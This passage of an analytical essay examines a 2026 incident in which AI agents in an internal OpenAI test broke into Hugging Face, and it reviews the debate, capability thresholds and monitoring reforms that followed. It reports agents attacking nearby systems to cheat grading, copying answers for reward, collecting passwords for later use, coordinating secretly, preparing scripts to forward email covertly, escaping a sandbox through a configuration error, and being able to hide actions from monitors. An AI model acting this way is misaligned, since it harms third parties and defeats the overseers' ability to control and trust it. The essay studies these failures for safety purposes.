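AISI's evidence is less clear because AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional exercise. If an agent thought the maintainer was imaginary, its mistake was partly factual.

In later experiments, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The model was no worse at hacking under those conditions.

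OpenAI then compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its next model, Astra, which is much better at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the comparison used the hardest tasks from the July test and gave each model a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a more capable model can also be better behaved. But OpenAI designed the comparison after studying the incident, so it tests whether training can remove a known failure. Even after a perfect score, a company running thousands of agents could still see many of them misbehave. If a model behaves well in all of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 out of 10,000 agents. The July agents had also thought hard about how OpenAI would grade them,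 and a model that does this might behave well because it suspects a test.

The agents seem mostly to have been pursuing a passing score, and OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work. One of them broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward.

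But some agents taking an exam stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords because these might be useful to the group later. This was a small, clumsy instance of the power-seeking that Soares and Carlsmith expect.

### An attempted takeover in miniature, or bad brakes?

Christiano compares the Hugging Face attack to an attempted takeover. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with his lectures, the main differences were that the agents had no ambition to take over and didn't see people as obstacles to overcome. The other steps of a takeover were there, including secret communication, coordination, break-ins and the capture of the computers the agents were running on.

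Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, disagrees in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if people train and monitor them better. He blames the narrow targets that companies use in training, such as how many tasks a model completes or how much users approve of it, because a model that pursues such a target relentlessly will learn to cheat. He writes that AI may just be a car with faulty steering and brakes, rather than the supercar with a mind of its own that others see.

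Acemoglu and Christiano both think the trouble comes from training models to get high scores, but they differ over whether anyone knows how to fix it. Acemoglu would use simpler targets that are harder to game, and would give models narrow jobs with measures chosen carefully for each. Christiano thinks the available fixes are promising but not yet reliable.

OpenAI's experiments partly support Acemoglu, since better training and ordinary safeguards made a large difference. The narrow applications he favors would have helped less, because the agents at Hugging Face were already doing a narrow job with a simple measure of success. A model built only for computer security would be just as good at hacking and could misuse that skill for the same reason.

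Neither account requires superintelligence, and the distinction may not matter much to someone whose systems the agents attack. Agents without adequate controls become more dangerous as they grow more capable. Observers could distinguish the two accounts by whether misbehaviour fades as companies set better targets for their agents or keeps returning in new forms.

One later incident is weak evidence for the second possibility. Hindustan Times reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI was not certain of the cause but suspected its own attempts to teach models to resist *prompt injections*, hidden instructions that outsiders plant to hijack an AI system. If so, a safety measure helped produce a new kind of misbehaviour.

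### One threshold for each dangerous ability

Developers had partly prepared for uneven growth by setting *capability thresholds*. Each threshold is a level of one dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI published its system of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covers areas including biology, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model can reach Critical in one area while remaining unremarkable in others, so OpenAI can add safeguards without deciding whether the model counts as AGI.

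According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

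OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, with stronger protections and its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a smaller group.

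A Critical model came about seven months after the first High one. The threshold gave warning before the release, and OpenAI responded with real safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can be released if it has the protections its rating requires, and OpenAI judged that Astra had them.

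The thresholds did much less to prevent the July attack. Astra took no part in it. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, and the main model involved was an internal one of comparable size. Yet these agents broke into Hugging Face by finding new flaws without human direction, which sounds close to the definition of Critical. One could argue that the attack didn't meet that definition because Hugging Face wasn't well enough protected, or because no single agent carried out the whole attack. The second argument would still leave a gap in the ratings, because a rating for one model doesn't measure what a group of its copies can do by pooling their work.

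Thresholds also measure a model's abilities rather than its inclinations, and they measure each ability separately. AISI's worst case combined hacking with an attempt to manipulate a person, so a test of hacking alone would have captured only part of the danger. OpenAI's strongest protections were on the models it offered to customers, while the July agents ran in an internal test with weaker protections. OpenAI accepted some of this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it said it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

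### Pauses and repairs

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then resumed them one type at a time. It also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI also now requires monitors on all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour would be a large improvement on eight days. In July, more than 50 agents had found the message board within a few hours of the first message, so a response that fast might have stopped the group while it was small. OpenAI estimates that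 the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is a substantial expense for a company to take on voluntarily.

The repairs didn't prevent another incident in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

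On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI presumably missed much of that activity when it happened.

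Gradualists were right that weaker systems would fail first. The failures of 2026 came early, happened repeatedly and did limited damage, and they led OpenAI to delay valuable work. This is considerably better than having no warning before disaster, as some people who expect a sudden takeoff have feared. But the warnings were less visible than gradualists need them to be. OpenAI had most of the signs by the end of June but didn't act on their full meaning until another company had been harmed as a result. The fixes worked best against failures that people had just studied.

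It is uncertain how much time the warning gave. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the first swarm that could do this would arrive only 8 to 14 months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly six weeks of that period to go from its first proper alert to restarting its largest training run, and had another escape within a month. There would be time for several more rounds of correction, but not many. Amodei is arguing for a slower pace, and his forecast may be wrong about the date.

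The public has also started to see AI attacks where there aren't any. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he said he was 98 percent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes such as a software bug and a router installation. False alarms like this could make people slower to believe a real warning.

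METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's findings. This would help most if reported incidents became rarer, because no one could tell from a company's own count whether models had learned to respect their limits or had become better at hiding what they do.
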